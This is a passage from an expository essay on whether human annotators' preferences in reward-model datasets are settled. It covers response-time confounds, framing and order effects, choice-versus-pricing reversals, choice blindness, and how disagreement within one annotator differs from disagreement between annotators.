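It is also unclear how well these methods work on ordinary annotation data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score two replies further apart when the annotator chose between them quickly. In simulations where every annotator worked at a different pace, this method matched a standard reward model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. But the simulations had a link between response time and strength of preference built in.

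Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between AI replies by 227 crowdworkers, and found that response times did not usefully indicate how strong a preference was. The method was probably not the problem, because it improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points when they used agreement among annotators as the signal instead. They suspect that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge the replies on several qualities and give reasons. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models do not record response times, so there has been little opportunity to test them on simpler tasks.

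### Reading times and other confounds

Annotators spend much of their time reading. Two 300-word replies take two minutes to read at 300 words a minute and three minutes at 200. That one-minute difference is about thirty times the gap in response time between contested and easy comparisons in the kidney study. Logged times may include other delays too. Rubinstein's website, for example, measured the time from when the server received a request for a problem to when it received the answer, so a slow connection would count as thinking time. He found so much variation that he considers response times from small samples meaningless.

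Practice also affects response times. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which subjects averaged 20.7 seconds per problem over their first 15 decisions and 8.1 seconds over their last 15. They also became more consistent. The paper suggests that those who learned to maximise utility were discovering or constructing their preferences during the experiment, but people also get faster as they get used to a task. A detector that compared times across a whole session would therefore flag too many early decisions.

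There is a partial correction for each of the main confounds.

| Confound | Correction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long texts | Compare texts of similar length, or start the clock after reading | Some texts of the same length are harder to follow |
| Reading speed and general pace | Compare each person only with herself | Her pace may change during the session |
| Practice | Compare answers from the same stage of a session | People learn at different rates |
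| Low effort | Add attention checks and look for impossibly fast answers | People may pass the checks and skim the rest |
| Interruptions | Record when the person leaves the page, and use medians | Her mind may wander while the page is open |

Starting the clock after reading is probably the most useful of these for long replies. The annotator would read both replies, press a button when ready, and only then see the question. This removes most of the reading time from the measurement, but if she makes up her mind while reading, the clock records only how fast she clicks. Asking a question she could not have predicted, such as which reply would be more useful to a beginner, would reduce this problem.

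Low effort is harder to correct for because it makes answers faster. An annotator who skims two difficult replies may answer sooner than one who reads two easy replies carefully, so a hard decision can look like a clear preference. Comparing an annotator's response times only with her own does not help if she skims mainly when the texts are long or the choice is hard.

Interruptions do less damage if they are random. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that when their condition holds, it still holds after each response time is multiplied by a random factor unrelated to the choice. This result does not cover delays that depend on the choice, such as a page that loads more slowly for one of the options.

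Researchers often deal with interruptions by deleting the slowest answers. Boerstler and colleagues followed a standard procedure and excluded answers with times more than three standard deviations from the mean. This removes answers from people who stepped away, but it could also remove an answer from someone who spent several minutes trying to decide between two patients. A developer looking for decisions that preferences do not settle should keep these answers and, where possible, ask the annotator why they took so long.

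## Answers that change with wording, order or method

People also contradict themselves when the same question is worded differently. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Both groups had the same options, but most people who read about lives saved chose the first programme, and most who read about deaths chose the second.

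The wording here is a frame, a way of phrasing a question that does not change the options. One explanation for its effect is bias, meaning that people have a definite preference and at least one of the wordings leads them to choose against it. Another is that they have no preference between a certain loss of life and a gamble of this kind, so their choice depends on the wording.

Cailloux and Destercke treat framing effects as better evidence of missing preferences than random changes of answer, because frames change answers in a predictable direction. The predictable direction rules out random noise but not bias. They also define a preference as something that survives irrelevant changes of context, so framing effects show missing preferences by definition.

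The care plans show that the two cases can produce the same answers. Suppose the hospital prints two leaflets, one opening with recovery and the other with living at home. One patient gives health a definite weight of 0.57, so she prefers plan A, but the recovery leaflet raises her weight to 0.67 and the home leaflet lowers it to 0.47. She picks A after the recovery leaflet (6.35 against 4.99) and B after the home leaflet (5.59 against 5.35). A second patient, whose weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, gives the same answers if the recovery leaflet moves her to the top of her range and the home leaflet moves her to the bottom. Choosing B is a mistake for the first patient, but neither answer is a mistake for the second.

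Differences in presentation that look like mere framing can give people information. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) observes that shoppers may treat an endorsement or a "best-seller" banner as relevant to what they want. Similarly, a patient may assume that her doctors recommend whichever plan the leaflet describes first. Even in the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. Someone with settled preferences can reasonably answer two questions differently if she thinks they describe different options.

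The order of the options can affect people's choices even when they are almost certainly indifferent. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. A detector that reversed the order of two options and looked for changed answers would therefore flag many cases of indifference.

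### Choices that hold in every frame

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to use such choices without deciding which frame is the right one. They treat x as unambiguously chosen over y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. If C(X, f) stands for whatever she would choose from the menu X in frame f, then

x P* y if and only if, for every frame f and every menu X that contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, f).

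A detector could flag a decision whenever neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other. For both patients with the leaflets, it would then flag the choice between plans A and B but not the choice between A and C, because A is better than C at any weight on health above one third. The rule resembles the unanimity rule for sets of utilities, with frames in place of utility functions.

However, the rule doesn't allow for noise. Suppose a patient has a clear preference but makes a mistake in 2 percent of her answers. If the hospital asks her in 20 frames, she has a 33 percent chance of choosing the wrong plan at least once and being flagged. A new frame can remove a ranking but never add one, so more testing can only add gaps. A better detector would also ask each question twice in the same frame, and flag a decision only if answers change more between frames than within them.

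Even then, the gap could come from bias or indifference. The hospital could leave out frames that patients misunderstand, but it would need evidence that they misunderstood, such as wrong answers to a question about side effects. Cailloux and Destercke note that some researchers keep preferences complete by studying them in only one kind of task. A hospital that printed only the recovery leaflet would likewise get consistent answers from both patients, but only because it no longer checked whether a different leaflet would change them.

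### Learning from people who ignore the frame

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to recover preferences from people who choose the same option in every frame. They illustrate their methods with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans, where the frame is what happens to workers who do nothing.

Suppose a hospital gives each patient one of two forms at random. One has plan A already ticked, and 70 percent of the patients who get it choose A. The other has plan B ticked, and 40 percent choose A. If the tick never drives anyone away from a plan, the 40 percent who choose A against the tick would choose it on either form. By the same reasoning, the 30 percent who choose B when A is ticked would choose B on either form. The remaining 30 percent follow the tick. Among patients who ignore it, the share who prefer A is

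(A chosen when B is ticked) / [(A chosen when B is ticked) + (B chosen when A is ticked)] = 40/70,

or about 57 percent.

This figure describes only the patients who ignore the tick. If we know nothing about the others, the share of all patients who prefer A could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. To get a single figure for all patients, we have to assume that those who follow the tick have the same mix of preferences as those who ignore it. According to *Time is Knowledge* (2024), Goldin and Reck suggest making this assumption only among people with the same recorded characteristics. It could still fail, for example, if the sickest patients are the most likely to leave the form as it is and also care the most about health.

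The assumption is even harder to defend if some patients follow the tick because they have no preference. The method would attribute a preference for A to about 17 of every 30 people who follow the tick, whether or not any of them had one. It cannot identify who follows the tick, since each patient sees only one form. It does estimate how often the frame determines the choice, and a hospital could use that estimate to decide whether testing patients individually is worthwhile.

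The choice of method may make little difference to a forecast. *Time is Knowledge* uses vaccination data to predict what percentage of people would remain unvaccinated if everyone had to make an active choice. Goldin and Reck's formula gives 31.5 percent, simple averaging gives 32.3 percent, and a method based on response times gives 33.8 percent. These are predictions of what people would do, so the similarity of the results is not evidence that everyone had a preference.

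### Choosing and pricing

People can also rank two options differently when they choose between them than when they put a price on each. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who chooses the safer bet but prices it at $8 and the riskier one at $11 shows a preference reversal, because her prices imply that she prefers the riskier bet.

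Cailloux and Destercke describe a similar result for public spending. One programme would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean part of it for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48 percent chose the full clean-up. Another 170 people had to supply a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good, such as the cost of the partial clean-up. An answer above $250,000 implies that they prefer the partial clean-up at its actual price. Only 12 percent gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. The psychologists who ran the study suggest that people give more weight to the most prominent feature, here the pollution, when they choose than when they fill in a figure.

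We could ask the patients what autonomy score would make plan B exactly as good as plan A. The indifferent patient should answer 7, B's actual score. The patient whose weight on health ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 could give any answer from about 5.7 to 9. An answer of 6 would imply that she prefers B, but she may still choose A when she sees the plans side by side.

Economists and psychologists disagree about preference reversals much as they do about frames. Some conclude that people have no stable preferences, while others think people do have them but that choosing, pricing or both measure them with bias. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these results need neither explanation, because choosing and pricing may just be noisy to different degrees.

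Suppose a gamble is worth $12 to someone, so she should take $14 instead if we offer it. If her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses and $2 when she states a price, she will take the money 69 percent of the time, but 84 percent of the time she will price the gamble below $14, even though her preference is the same in both tasks.

Noise can produce opposite majorities in a group's choices and prices, even when everyone has a stable preference and usually acts on it in both tasks. Suppose half of a group prefers a sure payment to a gamble, chooses the payment 95 percent of the time and prices the gamble below it 60 percent of the time. The other half prefers the gamble, but chooses the payment 45 percent of the time and prices the gamble below it 5 percent of the time. Overall, 70 percent of choices but only 32.5 percent of prices favour the sure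 payment.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this idea on 323 earlier experiments and on 424 more from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated prices. In 72 percent of the earlier experiments and 80 percent of the recent ones, people favored the safer option more when choosing than when stating prices. The table shows how many experiments are statistically incompatible with stable preferences under different assumptions.

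| Assumption about noise and preferences | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise is identical in choices and prices | 67% | 55% |
| Noise and preferences are both symmetric and independent of each other | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and independent of preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

Most of these experiments are therefore compatible with stable preferences unless we assume that both methods are equally noisy. But the tests with weaker assumptions allow so many patterns that they would often miss real instability. So O'Donoghue and colleagues also linked each person's choices to her own prices in the recent studies. They divided these studies into 84 groups of experiments and, assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, rejected stable average preferences in 77 or 82 percent of the groups, depending on the estimation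 method.

These differences had no consistent direction. In about half of the groups, people were more cautious when choosing than when pricing, and in the rest they were less so. Choosing tended to make them more cautious when they compared a sure sum with a gamble that had two possible outcomes, but pricing did so when the gamble had three. O'Donoghue and colleagues do not explain this pattern, and they accept that a failed assumption could have caused some of the rejections. For example, the stated prices were not symmetric, since the typical price was $2.77 above the average.

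Their model, like other random utility models, gives every gamble one exact value for each person, so it cannot detect a missing preference. Someone who cannot rank a gamble against any sum from $10 to $14, and answers with a random number from this range, would seem to have a stable value of $12. Answers can therefore be "consistent with stable preferences" even when people's preferences are not settled. The analysis also does not cover bias from framing, which O'Donoghue and colleagues suspect can affect both methods.

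A better test for an individual, based on their argument, would be to repeat both tasks many times. If she has a fixed preference and her noise is symmetric, most of her choices and most of her prices should favour the same option. One reversal is weak evidence against this. But if she chooses $14 over the gamble nine times out of ten and prices the gamble above $14 nine times out of ten, symmetric noise is a poor explanation. Either she is biased in at least one task or she has no fixed value for the gamble.

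### Reworded prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that made the same request in different words and that the same people had rated for harm. In 16.7 percent of 281 cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers conclude that these people constructed their judgments from the wording.

This conclusion depends on whether the prompts in each pair really are equivalent, which one researcher judged.

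| Pair | What differs | Average scores | Gaps above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Common degrees among senior executives; the chief executive's college and major | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Software security | A researcher looking for weaknesses "without exploiting them"; a student asking for detailed steps | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor | Raising reactivity quickly and ignoring alarms; maximising power and suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

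The Goldman Sachs prompts are different questions, equivalent only in being harmless. In the software pair, the promise not to exploit weaknesses could matter to someone judging harm. The reactor prompts are both dangerous, but the one about ignoring alarms sounds more like sabotage, while the other could come from someone who wants more electricity. Its average score was 15 points lower, so people may have seen a difference the researcher did not. Scores of 100 and 0 from one person for these two prompts are harder to defend, though she may have misread one of them.

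Of the 47 large gaps, 42 came from the software and reactor pairs. People may have less settled views about technical requests, or the prompts in these pairs may have been less equivalent. The gaps could also be noise. No annotator rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so we do not know how much a person's scores would differ if the wording stayed the same. In four other pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to seem more harmful, but people scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder prompt in 7.9 percent of cases. Some of those answers were probably careless, and carelessness would also produce large gaps in the equivalent pairs.

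Ghafouri and colleagues also gave reworded items to 15 new participants. Two of them (about 13 percent) changed a score by at least 15 points, but the sample is too small to show how common framing effects are. In a larger study, researchers could ask some people to rate the same prompt twice and others to rate two versions of it. They could also ask a separate group whether the two versions make the same request.

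### Swapped choices

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them one reply on a new page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, it was the reply they had rejected. Only 18 of the 200 explanations included an objection that this was the wrong reply, so 91 percent of the swaps went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time.

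Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences when asked for them. But an annotator could miss a swap because she had forgotten the replies. The page showed only one reply, unlabeled, so she could not compare it with the other. Her explanation might then show whether she still had her original reasons.

| Content of the explanation | Number of swaps | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
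| Objected to the swap | 18 (9%) | She remembered her choice |
| Matched the reply she had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | She remembered her reasons but did not object |
| Matched the reply she had rejected | 42 (21%) | She had no firm preference, or had forgotten the replies |
| Too vague to match either | 71 (35.5%) | Unclear |

People who miss a swap may still have a preference. In 69 explanations, annotators gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered what they liked about a reply that was no longer on the screen. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine people who had not objected to any swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

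The 42 explanations in which annotators praised the reply they had rejected are better evidence of constructed preferences. One annotator had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended a less accurate reply as "specific and accurate". But the page required an explanation, and annotators who have forgotten their choice can usually find something good to write about the reply they are shown. AI models first sorted the explanations, and Wu checked the results. A second round of review moved 13 explanations to a different category.

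The 91 percent figure also does not mean that 91 percent of annotators' labels are unreliable, because an ordinary annotation platform records the first choice and does not swap it afterwards. To test whether annotators forgot their choice or had no preference, Wu could show them both replies again, without marking which one they chose earlier, and ask them to choose. An annotator who missed the swap but picked her original reply again probably had a preference and forgot what she chose.

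This test would need a comparison with unswapped choices, because a swap can change what people want. Wu cites a study in which people's later choices between faces followed the choices they had been led to believe they had made. Including pairs in which one reply is plainly better would also help. If annotators missed swaps just as often there, the misses would mostly reflect poor memory or attention.

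### Showing both frames

A more direct way to separate bias from a missing preference is to show the person both frames and ask which answer she stands by. The hospital could give a patient both leaflets, explain that they describe the same plans, and let her stand by one answer, both or neither. It should also let her say that she took different information from each leaflet, since her answers may then have been consistent.

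A patient who stands by both answers may be indifferent between the plans or have an indeterminate preference, as with contradictory answers to a repeated question. A small improvement to one plan could help to show which. If the patient with a weight of 0.57 can set aside each leaflet's emphasis, she will instead choose plan A and regard her choice of B as a mistake.

People do sometimes correct themselves in this way. Cailloux and Destercke mention the statistician Leonard Savage, who reported changing his preference after looking at a problem differently. He thought he had corrected an error, as we would expect if he had a determinate preference that the original presentation had hidden.

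But showing patients both leaflets also frames the choice. If the home leaflet is more vivid, the patient with a weight of 0.57 may still endorse B, the wrong answer for her. The hospital could check for this by varying which leaflet patients read last. Suppose 80 percent endorse A when the recovery leaflet comes last, but only 40 percent when the home leaflet does. Then the order determines the answer for at least 40 percent of patients, and their endorsements are no better than their original answers.

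This check works only for groups, because each patient can read the leaflets for the first time only once. To check an individual, the hospital could show her a third version a week later, such as a plain table of the two plans' scores. If she endorsed A but now picks B, her endorsement was not firm. If she picks A again, she probably has a preference, though she may have formed it while comparing the leaflets or may just remember what she said.

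The hospital should not treat a good explanation as proof either, since some of Wu's annotators gave plausible reasons for choices they had not made. It would be safer to hide the patient's earlier answers until she has seen both leaflets and answered again, so that she does not try to defend them.

A developer could use the same procedure for the reactor prompts by showing them together to an annotator who had scored them 100 and 0, and asking her to score both again. If she gave both 100, her earlier zero was probably a mistake or an effect of the wording. If she kept the scores far apart and explained why one request was worse, the prompts were not equivalent for her. But if she agreed that the requests were the same and still couldn't settle on a score, the developer should record that she couldn't decide instead of averaging the two scores to 50.

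## Why disagreement between annotators says little about any one person

Developers can rarely check whether an annotator would give the same answer again because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the most widely used preference datasets seldom have the same person rate the same reply twice. Some of these datasets do contain answers from several people, which lets developers measure disagreement between annotators instead. But half the annotators can choose one reply and half the other even when each of them has a firm preference, so their disagreement is weak evidence that any one person's preference is unsettled.

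### Variation within and between people

Suppose two hospitals each ask 100 patients to choose between care plans A and B, and about 50 patients at each hospital choose A. At the first hospital, half of the patients would choose A every time and the other half would choose B every time. At the second, every patient picks at random. If the hospitals ask again, nobody at the first will switch, but about half of the patients at the second will.

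Let pᵢ be the chance that patient i picks A when asked again, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. If we score A as 1 and B as 0, the answer of a randomly chosen patient has variance p̄(1 − p̄), which splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variation within people, and the variance of pᵢ is the variation between them. The first equals p̄ minus the average of pᵢ², and the second equals the average of pᵢ² minus p̄², so they add up to p̄(1 − p̄). This total is 0.25 in both hospitals, but all of it is between people in the first and within people in the second.

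One answer per patient only gives an estimate of p̄. If the patients are a random sample, each new answer is A with probability one half in both hospitals, so no statistical method can tell the hospitals apart from these answers alone. A second answer from each patient makes this possible, because patient i switches answers with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), while two randomly chosen patients disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). Dividing the average switching rate by the disagreement rate gives the share of the variance that lies within people, as long as nobody's pᵢ changes and nobody repeats an answer from memory.

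However, neither part of the variance measures indeterminacy, as the following groups of patients show.

| Group of patients | Choose A | Switch when asked again | Patients with an indeterminate preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a weight on health of 0.7 and half 0.3 | 50% | 0% | None |
| All have a weight of exactly 0.5 and toss a coin | 50% | 50% | None |
| All have a range from 0.4 to 0.6 and draw a new weight each time | 50% | 50% | All |
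| All have that range and take the plan their doctor mentions first, which is A for half of them | 50% | 0% | All |
| All have that range and read a leaflet that favours A | 100% | 0% | All |

A person may switch answers because their preference is indeterminate, but also because they are indifferent, there is noise in their answers, or they have changed their mind. Patients who follow their doctors never switch, so all the disagreement is between patients, even though none of them has a preference that settles the choice.

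### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of why pooled answers are hard to interpret. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. The utility u(a, z) of an option a depends on the hidden context z, and the chance that a beats b in the data is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is higher than u(b, z), with ties counting as half.

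Hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions she received or a random error in her judgement. In the first hospital, z is who the patient is, and in the second it is whatever sways the patient's choice that day. The definition deliberately covers both, so detecting hidden context does not by itself show which kind it is.

One method trains a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each reply. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance, which are used to calculate r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies' means. The rest comes from hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the model's input. In a test on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data,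 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mix of objectives. But the remaining 11 percent of variation in the helpfulness data could come from annotators with different tastes or from individual annotators who would answer differently on another day.

More data of the same kind would not help because comparisons, like one person's noisy choices, record which option seems better but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal which option has the higher average utility. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and can mention a grant for low-income families. If most students have high incomes and would slightly prefer to read about something else, a standard reward model will learn to leave the grant out, however much it would help the others. The model's scores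 would not show that every student had a clear preference.

Other methods resolve the ambiguity by assumption. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. This is the Boltzmann model with a β that differs between annotators and can be negative. If one annotator almost always chooses the first of two replies and another almost always chooses the second, the model must give one a large positive β and the other a large negative β. If the rewards differ by 1, β values of 4.6 and −4.6 give probabilities of 99 and 1 percent of choosing the reply with the higher reward. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative β as inexpert or adversarial behaviour, which would poorly describe half the patients in the first hospital.

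In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty in the text, along with variation in how people think. They train a language model to state a confidence that matches the split among annotators. If three of five annotators call a post offensive, the target is 0.6. This is a reasonable forecast of what another annotator would say, but it may not match the confidence of any of the five, since three could be certain the post is offensive and two certain it isn't.

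### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets of AI replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found that 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

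They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The table shows the most common.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
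| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than noise. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask the same annotators again. In one pair of replies, both say whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. Some annotators may always prefer the longer reply and others the shorter one. But an annotator with no settled view of how much detail is worth reading could choose either, and length would still be the cause of the disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

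People who want the same thing can still disagree because they read the task differently. Asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database server and another began to act like one. An annotator's preference between them depends on which response she thinks the user meant. Annotators can also interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference. Researchers would have to ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or test whether groups of annotators respond differently to several items that should measure the same thing.

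Annotators also differ in what they know and notice. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, and a reply recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. An annotator who knows this will mark the reply down, while one who doesn't may find it convincing. The second annotator probably also prefers correct answers, so she chose differently because she didn't know the facts, not because she has different preferences.

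These causes call for different responses. A developer could give long answers to people who prefer them and short answers to people who don't, rewrite the instructions if annotators read them differently, and check the facts if some annotators missed an error. A single measure of disagreement does not show which of these is appropriate.

Disagreement is also hard to predict from a reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between two scores identifies diverging pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models they trained to predict a distribution of answers reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. But these models learn to predict whether different people will disagree, so a high predicted spread still doesn't show that any one person is undecided.

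### Agreement with others and with oneself

In a few studies, several people labelled the same items and then labelled them again later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) selected 50 items from each of four language datasets, all ones on which the original annotators had often disagreed. Sixteen people labelled all of them twice, two weeks apart. The last column below gives the ratio of switching to disagreement, which also works for tasks with three labels.

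| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Share of variance within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

On these items, most of the apparent disagreement between people is inconsistency that each person would show when labeling the same item again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found something similar for hate speech in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023). Their twenty-two bilingual annotators agreed with one another 64.2 percent of the time and with themselves 74.5 percent of the time, which puts 71 percent of the variance within people. Both studies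 are small, and they asked people to classify texts, not to say which of two they prefer, so the shares for preferences could be quite different.

*Consistency is Key* tested whether the two kinds of agreement could be used to classify individual items. The expectation was that items would be subjective if people disagreed with others but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagreed with both. Two researchers then sorted the items by reading them, but they often disagreed with each other, and their final categories were not significantly related to either kind of agreement. The variance formula is still correct, but the size of each part does not show what caused it.

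Asking people a question only once can make their views seem firmer than they are. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They chose only one label in 83 percent of responses, and the paper infers that most individuals have clear judgments and that much of the variation comes from differences between them. But someone who chooses a single label can choose a different one later. In *Consistency is Key*, annotators doing the same kind of task changed their answers 27 percent of the time when asked again two weeks later.

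*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) provides better evidence of stable differences between people. Each participant judged 30 emotional scenarios. The researchers split each person's scenarios into two random halves and found that each person departed from the average in similar ways in both. This method requires a record of who gave each answer, but no repeated items. It can show, for example, that an annotator usually favours short replies, but not whether she would give the same answer if shown a particular pair again.

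Second answers can also differ because people have learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that people who labelled social influence techniques agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels, but notes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in skill. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated texts a second time and agreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores. This could not happen if each person's answers varied randomly around fixed chances, because differences between people can only add disagreement. The annotators may have converged on a common standard. But the researchers had picked many of the texts because the first scores were far apart, so those scores probably contained unusually large errors. Such errors would lower each annotator's agreement with their own earlier scores.

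### Unanimous panels

Agreement between annotators also does not show that any one person's preference is settled. Small panels often agree by chance. If each person answers by tossing a coin, three people will all agree one time in four, and four people one time in eight. In a new round of labelling reported in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave varied labels even to 12 items on which the original annotators had all agreed.

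Large panels are more informative. If 98 percent of a large panel choose A, then p̄(1 − p̄) is about 0.02, and the average switching rate under the same conditions cannot exceed 4 percent. This rules out widespread random answering, but only under those conditions. The patients who all read the leaflet favouring plan A would all choose it, but a second leaflet could reverse their choices.

Shared conditions seem to increase agreement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people marked where unusual events began and ended in videos. Those who started from an AI system's suggestions agreed with one another more than those who worked without suggestions (0.67 against 0.62 on an index of agreement). The suggestions may have helped people see the events more clearly, or just given them the same starting point.

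*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.98) on tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another. When the labels were more than a day apart, kappa was 0.33 lower. Timing may not be the cause, because long gaps were most common in later batches, when the annotators were also under academic pressure. Even so, a developer who saw only the tweets labelled together would greatly overestimate how settled the judgments were.

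Annotators can also agree for different reasons. In about 13 percent of cases in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, people gave the same label but explained it with different readings of the text. Conventions can also hide differences in people's preferences. If the instructions favour the shorter of two accurate replies, all the annotators may choose it, including those with no preference of their own about length.

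### Choosing what to ask again

Disagreement between annotators is still useful for deciding which questions to repeat. Abercrombie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between how much people agreed with one another on an item and how much they agreed with themselves. Some correlation is inevitable, because near-unanimity limits how often people can change their answers. For the same reason, a developer who can repeat only a few questions is most likely to find changed answers on the items where annotators disagree.

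A developer with 10,000 pairs like those in MultiPref could start with the 3,900 or so on which annotators diverge, and ask some of the same annotators to judge them again. The developer should also repeat a random sample of the other pairs, presenting the replies differently, to catch agreement that depends on how the replies were presented. Without that sample, the developer would overestimate how often people change their answers in general.

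To do this, the developer has to keep each person's answers. Both datasets had previously been published with only combined labels, so Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual ones, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement. Repeated answers from the same person are even rarer. *Consistency is Key* searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of those had repeated the items in the same session, when people could remember their first answer.

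*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that it is feasible to have people repeat a small set of comparisons between AI replies. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one reply much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then left the slight preferences out of their main analysis, which makes sense for training a predictor but discards the answers most useful for detecting indeterminate preferences. Each participant judged replies to her own questions, based on her own personal information, so these repeats cannot be compared with other people's answers to the same pair.

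*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) adds two checks on annotators who rated how similar two replies were. The annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and also rated some pairs of identical replies. They gave 46 of 48 identical pairs the highest score, so they were clearly paying attention, but they gave exactly the same rating of overall similarity in only 16 of 24 repeats.

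To estimate how much of a panel's disagreement comes from variation in each person's own answers, a preference dataset would need an anonymous identifier for each annotator, the time and order of each question, and some questions that the same people answer again in a later session. Two answers per person are enough for that estimate but not for classifying any one person, since someone who chooses by coin toss gives the same answer twice half the time. For the most important pairs of replies, the developer would have to go back to the individual annotators, ask for their reasons, and test whether a small improvement to one reply changes their choice.

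## Disagreement among reward models

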